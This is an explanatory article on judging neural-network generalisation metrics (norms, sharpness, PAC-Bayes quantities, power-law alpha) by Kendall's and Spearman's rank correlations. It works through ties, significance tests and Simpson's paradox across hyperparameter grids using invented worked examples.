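# Judging generalisation metrics by rank correlation when hyperparameters vary together

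## What is a generalisation metric, and why judge it by how it ranks models?

A generalisation metric is a number computed from a trained neural network, usually without test data, and used to predict how the network will compare with others on new data. Some papers call it a generalisation measure or a complexity measure. The simplest example is the number of weights in the network. Other metrics describe how large the weights are, how clearly the network separates classes, or how much small changes to the weights hurt its performance. Researchers commonly judge a metric by rank correlation. They train many networks, rank them by the metric and by their test results, and measure how far the two rankings agree.

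### Errors, grids and slices

Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten classes. Its training error is the share of the training photographs that it labels wrongly. Its test error is the share it labels wrongly among labelled photographs not used in training. If the network mislabels 1% of the training photographs and 9% of the test photographs, its generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error, is 8 percentage points.

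A hyperparameter is a choice made before training, such as the depth of the network (its number of layers) or the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights). Suppose a researcher trains one model for every combination of three depths (2, 4 and 8 layers) and four learning rates (0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03), which makes a grid of twelve models. The four models with 8 layers form a setting, a group that shares the values of some hyperparameters. They also form a slice, the narrowest kind of setting, because only one hyperparameter, the learning rate, varies among them. The grid has seven slices, three that fix the depth and vary the learning rate and four that fix the learning rate and vary the depth.

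With a third hyperparameter, a setting is no longer the same as a slice. If the researcher also tried two batch sizes (the number of examples used in each training step), the grid would hold 24 models. The eight models with 8 layers would still be a setting but not a slice, because both learning rate and batch size would vary among them. Real grids are much larger. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) used three values for each of seven hyperparameters, which makes 2,187 models. Each depth setting in that grid contains 729 models, while each slice contains three.

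### The main families of metric

Parameter counts and bounds on the VC dimension depend only on the architecture. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that networks of a given architecture could label in every possible way. Classical theory associates more capacity of this kind with a larger gap. In the grid of twelve, these metrics can differ between a 2-layer network and an 8-layer one, but at a given depth they are the same for all four learning rates.

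Norms measure the size of the weights, which each layer stores in a matrix. The Frobenius norm of the matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the spectral norm is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Researchers add, multiply or average these norms over the layers, and some versions measure the distance between the final weights and their initial values. The path norm treats the network as a whole. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, compute it by squaring every weight, feeding in an input of ones and adding the outputs. This in effect sums over every path a signal can take from input to output.

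An example's margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. Jiang and colleagues use the 10th percentile of the margins over the training set, because the minimum would depend on a single example that could be an outlier.

Sharpness describes how sensitive the training error is to small changes in the weights. One version is the inverse of the size of the largest change that keeps training error at or below 10%. A network in a "flat" region tolerates a large change, so its sharpness is low.

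PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") quantities come from a theory about networks with random weights. The theory bounds the average error of such a network by its training error plus a penalty, which grows as the distribution of the weights moves away from one that the researcher fixed before seeing the data. In practice the calculation resembles the one for sharpness. Yang and colleagues look for σ, the largest amount of random noise that the weights can take before the training loss rises by more than a set amount. One of their metrics, ‖w‖²/4σ² + log(m/σ) + 10, combines σ, a measure of flatness, with ‖w‖, the norm of all the weights, where m is the number of training examples.

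The last family of metrics uses the eigenvalues of each weight matrix multiplied by its own transpose. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) fit a power law to the upper tail of the eigenvalue distribution, in which the density of eigenvalues of size λ falls off as λ to the power −α. They then average α over the layers. A small α means a heavy tail, with relatively many very large eigenvalues. Under their theory of Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization, training builds correlations into the weights that make the tail heavier, so better networks should have a smaller α, around 2 or somewhat above it in the best ones. They call norms "scale" metrics and α a "shape" metric. Doubling every weight doubles the Frobenius and spectral norms but does not change α.

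| Family | What the calculation needs | Value that should go with better generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count, VC dimension | Architecture | Smaller |
| Frobenius, spectral and path norms | Final weights; also initial weights for distances | Smaller |
| Margin | Final weights and training data | Larger (smaller for the inverse margin) |
| Sharpness | Final weights and training data | Smaller |
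| PAC-Bayes quantities | Final weights and training data; initial weights in some versions | Smaller |
| Power-law exponent alpha | Final weights | Smaller |

This list is not complete. For example, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) also includes calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, and the variance of the gradients during training. The families also differ in what they predict. Yang and colleagues class norms, margins and PAC-Bayes quantities as predictors of the generalisation gap, and alpha as a predictor of test performance. When every network fits its training data almost perfectly, ranking the networks by either target gives nearly the same order.

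### The sign of a correlation

A positive correlation means that the metric orders models as predicted, even if the metric falls as accuracy rises. Suppose one network has an alpha of 2.5 and a test accuracy of 93%, and another has an alpha of 4 and an accuracy of 90%. The network with the lower alpha is more accurate, as predicted, so the pair counts in favour of the metric. Yang and colleagues reverse signs to follow this convention when they compare metrics with translation quality, where a higher score is better.

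The direction of the correlation has to be predicted beforehand. Yang and colleagues warn against taking a metric with a strongly negative correlation, reversing its sign and calling it a good predictor, because the same metric may correlate the other way in a different collection of models. They argue that if a theory requires a quantity to rise with quality and the quantity sometimes falls, the theory is incomplete, however strong the correlation.

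### Why look beyond a validation set?

People usually choose between the twelve networks by keeping some labelled photographs out of training, as a validation set, and seeing which network labels them best. This works well, so a metric is worth using only if it provides something that a validation set can't provide, or can't provide practically.

Florindo and Misturini (2026), in *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, point out that a validation set takes labelled examples away from training and may be unrepresentative. They also hope to help automated searches for architectures and hyperparameters. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020), which announced a contest to predict generalisation, makes a similar case for tasks where data are scarce. The argument is weaker where labels are plentiful, since 5,000 held-out photographs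 are enough to estimate a 9% error rate to within about one percentage point.

A stronger reason is limited access, since many people use networks that someone else trained. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, note that such users may have neither the training data nor the test data, and may not know the hyperparameters or even the loss function. They then cannot compute margins, sharpness, PAC-Bayes quantities or distance from the initial weights. They can use only metrics computed from the final weights, chiefly norms and alpha. Language models make the problem more common, because their training sets are typically web-scale and hard to obtain.

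The remaining reason is scientific, since a validation set shows which network does better but not why. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) places a useful theory between two extremes. An explanation based on VC dimension ignores almost everything about the trained network and gets the effects of width and depth wrong. An estimate from held-out data is accurate, but it depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data, so we learn nothing general from it. A useful theory is somewhat less accurate than the held-out estimate but depends on fewer details.

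### Explaining and selecting

These reasons amount to two purposes, and a metric may serve one without the other. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the difference with the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the flat boundary with the widest margin. Its error is provably at most of the order of ρ‖w‖/n, where w is the vector of learned weights, ρ the radius of the data and n the number of training examples. Multiplying w by ten after training makes the norm ten times as large but leaves the boundary and every prediction unchanged, so the norm cannot be a cause of the error. The norm may still be a good guide to the error among normally trained machines whose weights have not been rescaled, because there a large norm reflects data that were hard to separate.

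Somebody who only wants to select a model can accept that. They care about the test error of the model that the metric picks, so mistakes in the order of the poor models don't matter. Somebody who wants an explanation needs the metric to respond correctly to each change in training, across the whole range of conditions that the explanation covers. For this purpose, Dziugaite and colleagues reject averages and judge a theory by its weakest part. In their own experiments, Nakai and colleagues use rank correlation for a first screening, look separately for changes of a single hyperparameter on which the metric fails, and then examine which model it would have selected.

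### From bounds to rankings

Many of these metrics began as parts of a generalisation bound. A bound is a guarantee that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data,

true error ≤ training error + ε,

where the true error is the error rate on the whole population of possible inputs. The term ε depends on the number of training examples, on δ and often on a measure of complexity such as a norm. The natural test would be to compare the bound with the error that the network really makes. For most bounds this comparison is hopeless. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its test error was 5.84%. A norm-based bound put the error at no more than 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, since no error rate can exceed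 100% anyway. Bazinet and colleagues attribute the size of this one to the usual training loss, which pushes the norms of the weights upwards.

PAC-Bayes and compression methods can give better, meaningful bounds, but typically for a randomised or compressed version of the network. Bazinet and colleagues bound the original network's error by bounding the error of a simpler substitute and adding a limit on how often the two networks disagree, which they estimate from unlabelled data. Their best bound for CIFAR-10 is 17.36%, about three times the real error. They trained the substitute behind this bound on a random part of the labelled data and tested it on the rest, so the guarantee relies on the kind of held-out data that metrics should make unnecessary.

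Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, need no substitute. They divide the space of inputs into regions and count the training examples in each. For a large image network with a validation error of 0.2, they obtain an upper bound of 0.3 on the error, and their bound is non-vacuous for all 30 ImageNet networks they examined. But when Bazinet and colleagues computed a partition-based bound of Than and Phan's for their own CIFAR-10 network, it came to 90.58%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

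Even a tight bound may be useless for comparing models. In Than and Phan's computable version, once the training data and the regions are fixed and the loss is the plain error rate, every term except the training error is the same for all networks. If all twelve networks in the example fitted their training data perfectly, they would all receive the same guarantee. Conversely, three networks with gaps of 4, 6 and 9 points might have bounds of 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² per cent, which are worthless as guarantees but put the networks in the right order. Jiang and colleagues argue in the contest announcement that a vacuous bound can still be informative if it allows a comparison between models.

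Ranking also tests what defenders of bounds claim for them. Dziugaite and colleagues report the standard reply to complaints about vacuous bounds, which is that the constants are not optimal and the purpose is to identify qualitative behaviour. Ranking models correctly is about the least that a bound with this purpose should do, and a constant factor does not change the ranking. (Leaving out a term that differs from model to model could change it, and many of the metrics in the large comparisons do lack some lower-order terms.) Some bounds may fail this test, since Dziugaite and colleagues cite earlier work on bounds that grow with the size of the training set while the real gap shrinks, and changing the constants would not fix that. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, conclude that for modern networks one should read bounds as diagnostics for comparing cases.

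In their 2019 study, Jiang and colleagues also considered adding a metric to the training objective and seeing whether generalisation improves. But the extra term may make training harder, and ordinary training may already keep the metric low, in which case adding the term changes little and the test is uninformative. They settled on correlation, while warning that a hyperparameter can move both the metric and the generalisation gap without any causal link between the two. They defined an ideal metric as one that, for every pair of models in the grid, is higher for the model with the larger gap. They found no such metric, so the remaining question is how many pairs a metric ranks correctly, and which ones.

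## How does rank correlation turn a metric into a score?

The usual score is Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of models and counts how often the metric and the test results agree about which of the two is better. A pair is concordant if the model that the metric prefers also has the lower test error, and discordant if it has the higher one. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and n models,

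τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where the denominator is the total number of pairs. Tau runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical. A metric unrelated to test error scores about 0.

The six models below are invented. For both metrics, theory predicts that lower values go with lower error.

| Model | Test error | Sharpness | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
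| A | 5% | 1.4 | 20 |
| B | 6% | 1.1 | 30 |
| C | 7% | 2.3 | 40 |
| D | 8% | 1.9 | 10 |
| E | 9% | 3.6 | 50 |
| F | 12% | 3.0 | 60 |

Six models make 15 pairs. A has lower sharpness than C and a lower error, so that pair is concordant. A has higher sharpness than B but a lower error, so that pair is discordant. C and D are also discordant, as are E and F. The other 12 pairs are concordant, so tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. The path norm ranks D first, ahead of A, B and C, but orders everything else correctly, so it also has three discordant pairs and a tau of 0.6.

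### From tau to the share of correct pairs

Sharpness orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, or 80%, although its tau is 0.6. If no models tie, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so the share of correct pairs is (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0 means half the pairs are right, the share expected from random guessing, and a tau of 0.8 means 90% are right.

When there are no ties, the share of pairs that agree is (1 + tau)/2, not tau itself. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) uses tau to check whether metrics for a model's uncertainty estimates rank models by their usefulness in decisions. It describes a tau of 0.8 as agreement on 80% of pairwise comparisons, but with five models and no ties, nine of the ten pairs agree. Reading tau as the share doesn't change which metric comes out ahead, but it understates how often each metric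 is right. In the paper's case study of a wind farm that sells electricity, the two best metrics have a median tau of 0.16. That corresponds to agreement on 58% of pairs, which is slightly better than guessing, whereas 16% would be far worse than guessing.

### Spearman's coefficient

Some studies use Spearman's coefficient instead, which compares the positions of the models in the two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's position by the metric and its position by test error, then without ties

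ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Sharpness moves each of the six models by one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 6 and Spearman's ρ is 0.83. The path norm moves D by three places and A, B and C by one each, so the squares add up to 12 and ρ is 0.66. The two metrics have the same Kendall's tau, but ρ is lower for the path norm because squaring gives extra weight to large displacements. Tau is the same for one large displacement as for several small ones if they reverse the same number of pairs.

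Spearman's coefficient is often larger than Kendall's tau, as it is for both metrics here, so a Spearman coefficient of 0.83 in one paper and a tau of 0.6 in another may describe equally good metrics.

### Ties

Two models tie if they have the same metric value or the same test error, and a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. Ties are unavoidable when the metric is the parameter count. In the grid of three depths and four learning rates, the parameter count takes three values, each shared by four models, so 18 of the 66 pairs tie.

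Suppose that every shallower network in this grid has a lower error than every deeper one, as the parameter count predicts, and that no two errors are equal. The parameter count then orders all 48 remaining pairs correctly. The formula above, known as tau-a, still divides by all 66 pairs and gives 0.73. (For tau-a, the share (1 + τ)/2 counts each tied pair as half right.) Tau-b uses a smaller denominator,

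τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)),

where N is the number of pairs, T₁ the number that tie on the metric and T₂ the number that tie on test error. It gives 48/√(48 × 66) = 0.85. Even tau-b cannot reach 1 here, because the test errors distinguish models that the parameter count does not. A paper that reports only "Kendall's tau" may mean either version. Tau-b is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library, and Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, chose it for comparing rankings of language models in which some models may be equally good.

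The choice between tau-a and tau-b matters more within a slice. The four networks with 8 layers have the same parameter count, so all six pairs tie. Tau-a is 0/6, or zero, while tau-b is 0/0, which is undefined. Anyone who averages tau over slices has to decide how to treat these ties. The grid has four slices in which depth varies, where the parameter count scores 1, and three in which the learning rate varies, where the parameter count is constant. If the constant slices count as zero, the average is 0.57. If the software drops them, the average is 1, even though the parameter count cannot predict anything about learning rates.

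Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found the same loophole in machine translation, where researchers judge automatic metrics by how well they reproduce human ratings of translations. They rounded a metric's finely graded scores into a few equal-width buckets. The average tau-b rose by a large margin because the rounding made the metric constant on many of the hardest groups of translations, which then dropped out of the average. Counting constant groups as zero closes the loophole, but it also penalises a metric for correctly predicting no difference.

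None of the usual versions of tau rewards a correctly predicted tie. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the last two items, so it gets one pair in 15 wrong. A second metric gives six different scores in the right order, so it wrongly separates all six tied pairs. Their tau-b values are almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.77. The paper recommends reporting the share of pairs that a metric either orders correctly or correctly calls a tie, which is 93% for the first metric and 60% for the second. The problem is less visible for neural networks because measured test errors are rarely identical, but many differ only by chance. Some studies therefore leave out pairs whose difference is within the noise.

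### What tau does not measure

Tau depends only on order. If model F had an error of 40% instead of 12%, neither tau in the example would change. Tau would also stay the same if the researcher took the logarithm of a positive metric, squared it or applied any other transformation that keeps its values in the same order.

This is useful for vacuous bounds, whose scale has no clear meaning. Suppose a bound puts the six models in the right order and grows tenfold from each model to the next. Its tau is 1. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is 0.86 for the bound and 0.97 for its logarithm, even though the change of scale does not affect the bound's quality.

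Pearson's correlation is also sensitive to extreme values. When Deutsch and colleagues added one distant point to the scores of a noisy metric, its Pearson correlation became 0.99, while its tau was 0.82. In a grid, one network that failed to train and ended with enormous weights could have the same effect. But Pearson's correlation is the better choice when the sizes of the differences matter, for example when somebody wants to estimate the size of a network's generalisation gap from the metric.

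Tau also gives every pair equal weight, so mistakes among the best models count no more than mistakes among the worst. Easy pairs can therefore supply much of the score. If 25 of 100 networks failed to train, a metric that correctly separates the failures from the rest, but orders the networks within each group no better than chance, has an expected tau of 0.38. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, found something similar in metrics that grade captions for photographs. They split tau into two parts, one for separating the captions with the lowest human score from the rest and one for ranking the others. The first part, in which modern metrics hardly differ, supplied most of the reported correlation.

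### Small samples and related models

A slice with three models has three pairs, so without ties its tau can only be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. A metric that ordered the models at random would have a one in six chance of scoring a perfect 1. With six models, tau can take more values, but a random order would still score 0.6 or more about 7% of the time. The results for sharpness and path norm in the table are therefore weak evidence of how well either metric predicts generalisation.

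For n independent models without ties, the standard deviation of tau under random ordering is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))).

When a metric is unrelated to generalisation, the standard deviation of tau is 0.64 for three models, 0.22 for twelve and 0.014 for the 2,187 models in the grid of Jiang and colleagues. With a standard deviation of 0.014, even a tau of 0.05 would be highly significant. But the formula behind these figures holds only for independent models, and the models in a grid share depths, learning rates and other choices.

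The grid of twelve shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that depth has a large effect on both the metric and the test error, and that the learning rate only adds small random variation. If the metric happens to put the three depths in the right order, all 48 pairs with different depths are concordant. The 18 pairs with equal depths split about evenly, so tau is about 0.73. According to the formula, an unrelated metric would do this well about once in 2,000 attempts. But three depths have only six possible orders, so a metric that ordered them at random would get them right once in six attempts. Adding more learning rates would reduce the formula's standard deviation further without providing more evidence about depth.

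Studies of text and image metrics handle a related problem by resampling. The bootstrap draws a new data set at random from the old one, with replacement, and recomputes the correlation. Repeating this many times shows how much the correlation varies. Zhang and colleagues draw whole images, each with all its captions, because the scores for one image are not independent. For a grid, the equivalent would be to draw all the networks of one depth together.

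Each network in a grid belongs to both a depth and a learning rate, which is a further complication. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, studied data with this crossed structure, in which every summary comes from one of several systems and one of several source texts. They computed 95% intervals for a metric's Pearson correlation on half of the systems and texts, then checked whether the intervals contained the correlation on the other half. When they compared systems by their average scores on three data sets, the intervals contained that correlation 58% to 70% of the time if they resampled only the texts, 76% to 81% if they resampled only the systems, and 82% to 98% if they resampled both.

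The lesson applies only partly to grids. Summarisation data contain dozens of systems and texts, but a grid may have three depths, and we can learn little about other depths by resampling three values. Retraining every network with new random seeds is a more practical check, but it only measures how much tau would vary on the same grid.

### Comparing two metrics on the same models

Suppose one metric has a tau of 0.60 on a grid and another has 0.68. To compare them, Zhang and colleagues compute the difference between the two correlations in every bootstrap draw and check whether the interval for that difference excludes zero. Checking whether separate intervals for the two metrics overlap would be wrong because, as they explain, metrics scored on the same samples share most of their random variation, since an easy sample raises both correlations.

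An older method, the Hotelling–Williams test, also allows for the correlation between the two metrics, but it assumes normally distributed data and Pearson correlations. Mrkvička and Radimský (2026), in *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors*, point out that it does not apply to tau. They also found in simulations that the paired bootstrap is too cautious for tau when samples are small or the two predictors are strongly related, so it misses real differences. Their alternative works by swapping:

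1. Compute the difference between the two taus.
2. Replace each metric's values by ranks.
3. For each model, toss a coin, and on heads exchange the ranks that the two metrics gave it.
4. Recompute the difference, and repeat the procedure thousands of times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of results, including the original one, at least as far from zero as the original difference.

If the two metrics are interchangeable, the swaps should make no systematic difference. Mrkvička and Radimský call the test exact, but it assumes interchangeability, which is a stronger condition than equal taus. For example, sharpness and the path norm in the table have equal taus but make quite different mistakes. Swapping can also create artificial ties, although the paper says it does not. If two metrics rank three models 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, exchanging only the first model's ranks leaves the first metric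 with 2, 2, 3.

The swapping test needs at least six models to show a significant difference between two metrics at the 5% level. A single slice of three models allows only eight patterns of swaps. Swapping nothing and swapping everything always give differences of the same size, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/8, or 0.25. The test also treats the models as independent. Swapping all the networks of one depth together would respect the structure of the grid, but three depths again allow only eight patterns.

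Comparing many metrics requires a further correction. Thirty metrics form 435 pairs, and if all thirty were equally good, a test at the 5% level would declare about 22 pairs different. Zhang and colleagues use Holm's procedure, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows and keeps the chance of even one false claim below 5%. Significance tests can show that much of a field's apparent progress is not statistically significant. When Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested summarisation metrics against ROUGE, a simple measure of word overlap from 2004, only two newer metrics were significantly better in several of the settings they tried.

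## Why can the correlation over a whole grid contradict the correlation inside one setting?

A pooled correlation compares every pair of models in a grid. Some pairs share a setting, such as the same depth, and others do not. The pairs that span different settings are more numerous, so if a metric orders them well, the pooled correlation can be positive even when the metric misorders every pair that somebody tuning one architecture would compare.

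### Splitting tau into two parts

In the grid of three depths and four learning rates, 18 of the 66 pairs share a depth and 48 do not. We can count concordant and discordant pairs separately among the 18 and the 48 and then add the results, so

τ = w × τ_within + (1 − w) × τ_across,

where τ_within is tau over the pairs that share a depth, τ_across is tau over the other pairs, and w is the share of pairs that share a depth, here 18/66 or 0.27. This is exact for tau-a, however the researcher groups the models. It fails for tau-b, because the correction for ties in its denominator does not split in the same way.

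*In correlation do we trust?* (Denuit, Trufin and Zuyderhoff, 2024) derives the same identity for actuaries, who use Kendall's tau to look for links between insurance claims and customer characteristics. Its version is for a large population instead of a finite grid, so three equally large groups give w = 1/3. In the grid, w is slightly smaller because a model cannot form a pair with itself.

τ_within weights each setting by its number of pairs, so settings with more models count more. Taylor (1987), in *Kendall's and Spearman's Correlation Coefficients in the Presence of a Blocking Variable*, compared several alternative weights. Suppose a metric has a tau of 0.8 among ten models of one depth and 0.2 among forty models of another. The plain average is 0.5. Weighting by pairs gives 0.23, because the larger group supplies 780 of the 825 pairs, and weighting each tau by the inverse of its variance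 gives 0.30. In Taylor's simulations with groups of 10 and 40 and a true correlation of 0.4, a test based on the plain average detected the association in 49% of samples, compared with 71% when weighting by pairs and 76% when weighting by inverse variance.

In a complete grid, every depth has the same number of models and the three methods agree. But grids often have gaps. Jiang and colleagues, for example, discarded the networks that did not reach the target training loss, fewer than 5% of the total.

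### Two metrics with opposite strengths

The table below gives invented test errors for the twelve models and the values of two invented metrics, A and B. Each cell lists the values for learning rates 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001, in that order. For both metrics, a lower value is supposed to mean a better model.

| Layers | Test error (%) | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0, 5.5, 6.0, 6.5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
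| 4 | 7.0, 7.5, 8.0, 8.5 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 8 | 9.0, 9.5, 10.0, 10.5 | 12, 11, 10, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Metric A ranks the depths correctly but ranks the learning rates within each depth backwards. It therefore orders 48 of the 66 pairs correctly and 18 incorrectly, so its pooled tau is 30/66, or +0.45, even though its tau is −1 inside every depth. Metric B ranks every pair the opposite way, so its pooled tau is −0.45 and its tau inside every depth is +1.

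Suppose a practitioner picks whichever of the twelve networks has the lowest metric value. With metric A, this is the 2-layer network with a learning rate of 0.001, which has an error of 6.5%. It is the worst of the 2-layer networks but better than all the deeper ones. With metric B, the practitioner picks an 8-layer network with an error of 9.0%, and eight of the other networks have lower errors.

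Now suppose the practitioner has settled on 8 layers and only needs a learning rate. Using metric A, which has the positive pooled score, they would choose 0.001 and get an error of 10.5%. That is the highest error in the grid, and a learning rate chosen at random would give 9.75% on average. Using metric B, which has the negative pooled score, they would choose 0.03 and get 9.0%, the lowest error at that depth.

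A practitioner who used metric A to choose the depth and metric B to choose the learning rate would find the best network in the grid, which has an error of 5.0%. But the practitioner could not tell from the two pooled scores which metric to use for which choice.

### Simpson's paradox

The contradiction is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with numbers from a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so the treatment looks useless. Yet 61% of men recover with treatment and 57% without it, as do 44% and 40% of women. Men recover more often whether or not they are treated, and most of the treated patients are women, which lowers the treated group's overall rate.

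Denuit and colleagues define the paradox for Kendall's tau more broadly, as any case where the pooled tau is higher than tau in every group or lower than tau in every group, even if the sign stays the same. By this definition, metric A shows the paradox in both directions. If we group the networks by depth, tau is −1 in every group, below the pooled 0.45. If we group them by learning rate, each group contains three networks of different depths, which metric A orders perfectly, so tau is +1 in every group, above the pooled value. The correlation inside a setting therefore depends on which hyperparameters the setting holds fixed.

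Denuit and colleagues also show that the paradox can occur only if the average tau across groups lies outside the range of the taus within groups. For two groups, this condition guarantees that some group sizes produce the paradox, but other sizes may not.

A complete grid combines every depth with every learning rate equally often, which rules out the paradox when comparing hyperparameter values, though not for every comparison. If a learning rate of 0.03 gives a lower error than 0.001 at every depth, it must also give a lower average error over the whole grid. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an association cannot reverse if the grouping variable is unrelated to the treatment. Experimenters can meet this condition because they assign the treatment, which here is the learning rate.

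But a metric's values result from training, not from the experimenter's choice, and they can be systematically higher at one depth than at another. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) gives a condition that applies to numerical quantities like these. If X has the same distribution in every group, and higher values of X make higher values of Y more likely inside every group, then they also do so in the pooled data. A metric with the same distribution at every depth therefore could not show this kind of reversal when we pool the depths. Metric A does not meet the condition, since its values run from 1 to 4 at 2 layers and from 9 to 12 at 8 layers.

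Martin and Mahoney, who applied the term to generalisation metrics, reported such reversals in trained networks.

### Hyperparameters as common causes

Jiang and colleagues warned that a hyperparameter can be a common cause of changes in the metric and in the generalisation gap, even if the metric itself has no effect on the gap. They wanted to distinguish this from the case in which the hyperparameter changes the metric, which then reduces the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake up with a headache, because drinking causes both. The association disappears among people who drank equally.

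Denuit and colleagues work out the size of the effect for an insurance policy that covers two kinds of claim. Customers belong to one of two hidden risk classes, and inside each class the two kinds of claim are independent, so tau is zero in both. The pooled tau is

τ = 2p₀p₁ (q₀ − q₁)(h₀ − h₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of customers in the two classes, q₀ and q₁ the probabilities of the first kind of claim, and h₀ and h₁ those of the second. If one class is riskier on both counts, tau is positive. If each class is riskier on one count, tau is negative. If the classes differ in only one kind of claim, one of the brackets is zero and so is tau. The same logic applies to depth, which creates a spurious correlation only if it moves both the metric and the test error.

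Jiang and colleagues calculated the pooled tau of a hypothetical metric that captures the depth of a network perfectly but orders networks of equal depth at random. In their grid of seven hyperparameters, it would be 0.362. Two thirds of the pairs in that grid differ in depth, so by the identity above, tau over those pairs must be about 0.54, and depth alone orders about 77% of them correctly. The path norm, a real metric that uses every weight in the network, had a pooled tau of 0.373. This score cannot rule out that the path norm merely reflects depth, though it does not show that either.

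Splitting the models by depth removes depth as a common cause. Whether a split is appropriate depends on the causal relations, which cannot be determined from the correlations alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Simpson's treatment with birth control pills. In its example, the pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. Comparing pregnant women only with pregnant women would leave out the part of the pills' overall effect that comes from preventing pregnancy.

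If a metric affects test error partly through the final training loss, comparing only networks with equal training loss hides part of its effect. Splitting networks by depth avoids this problem because the researcher sets the depth before training, so the metric cannot affect test error by changing it. But splitting by depth leaves other common causes in place. Among networks with 8 layers, for example, the learning rate may still change both the metric and the error.

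### How the grid changes the score

The share w depends on how many values the experimenter tries. In a complete grid with k depths and m models at each depth, w = (m − 1)/(km − 1). The table below shows what happens to metric A if it still orders all pairs of different depth correctly and all pairs of equal depth wrongly.

| Depths | Learning rates | Pairs of equal depth | All pairs | Tau of metric A |
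|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 66 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 4 | 36 | 276 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 12 | 198 | 630 | 0.37 |

In every row, the metric is equally good at comparing models across depths and equally bad at comparing models of the same depth. Adding depths raises its score and adding learning rates lowers it. With three depths, though, the score always stays above 1/3, because fewer than a third of the pairs share a depth however many learning rates there are. Denuit and colleagues prove a related result: if tau has one value inside every group and another between every two groups, the pooled tau is furthest from the value inside the groups when all groups are equally large. In a complete grid, every depth has the same number of models, so for a given number of depths the comparisons between depths have as much influence as possible.

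Changing the range of a hyperparameter leaves w unchanged but alters τ_across. In the example, each step to a deeper network adds 2 points to the error, and each step to a lower learning rate adds half a point. Suppose that metric A equals depth's contribution to the error minus the learning rate's contribution, which gives the order in the first table. Now suppose the three depths are closer together, so that each step adds only 0.4 points. Metric A then orders a pair of different depth correctly only if depth contributes more to the difference in error than the learning rate does, which is true of 18 of the 48 pairs. The 18 pairs of equal depth are still wrong, so the pooled tau is (18 − 48)/66, or −0.45. With steps of 0.7 points it would be 0.03. The same metric can therefore have a positive, negative or near-zero score, depending on how far apart the depths are.

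Spearman's coefficient responds to the range in a slightly different way. Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, show that for grouped data it is approximately

ρ ≈ ρ_between √(b_X b_Y) + ρ_within √((1 − b_X)(1 − b_Y)),

where ρ_between compares the medians of the groups, ρ_within compares observations inside groups, and b_X and b_Y are the shares of the variance in the ranks of X and Y that lie between groups. These weights depend on how far apart the groups are, whereas w depends only on their sizes. In one of the paper's simulated cases, ρ_between is 0.79 and ρ_within is −0.68. A little under half of the variance lies between groups, so the two nearly cancel and the pooled coefficient is 0.05.

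In the first table, the ranks at different depths do not overlap, and 89.5% of the variance in ranks is between depths. Metric A therefore has a Spearman coefficient of 0.895 − 0.105, or 0.79. This looks much more convincing than its tau of 0.45, but metric A still ranks the learning rates in reverse order at every depth.

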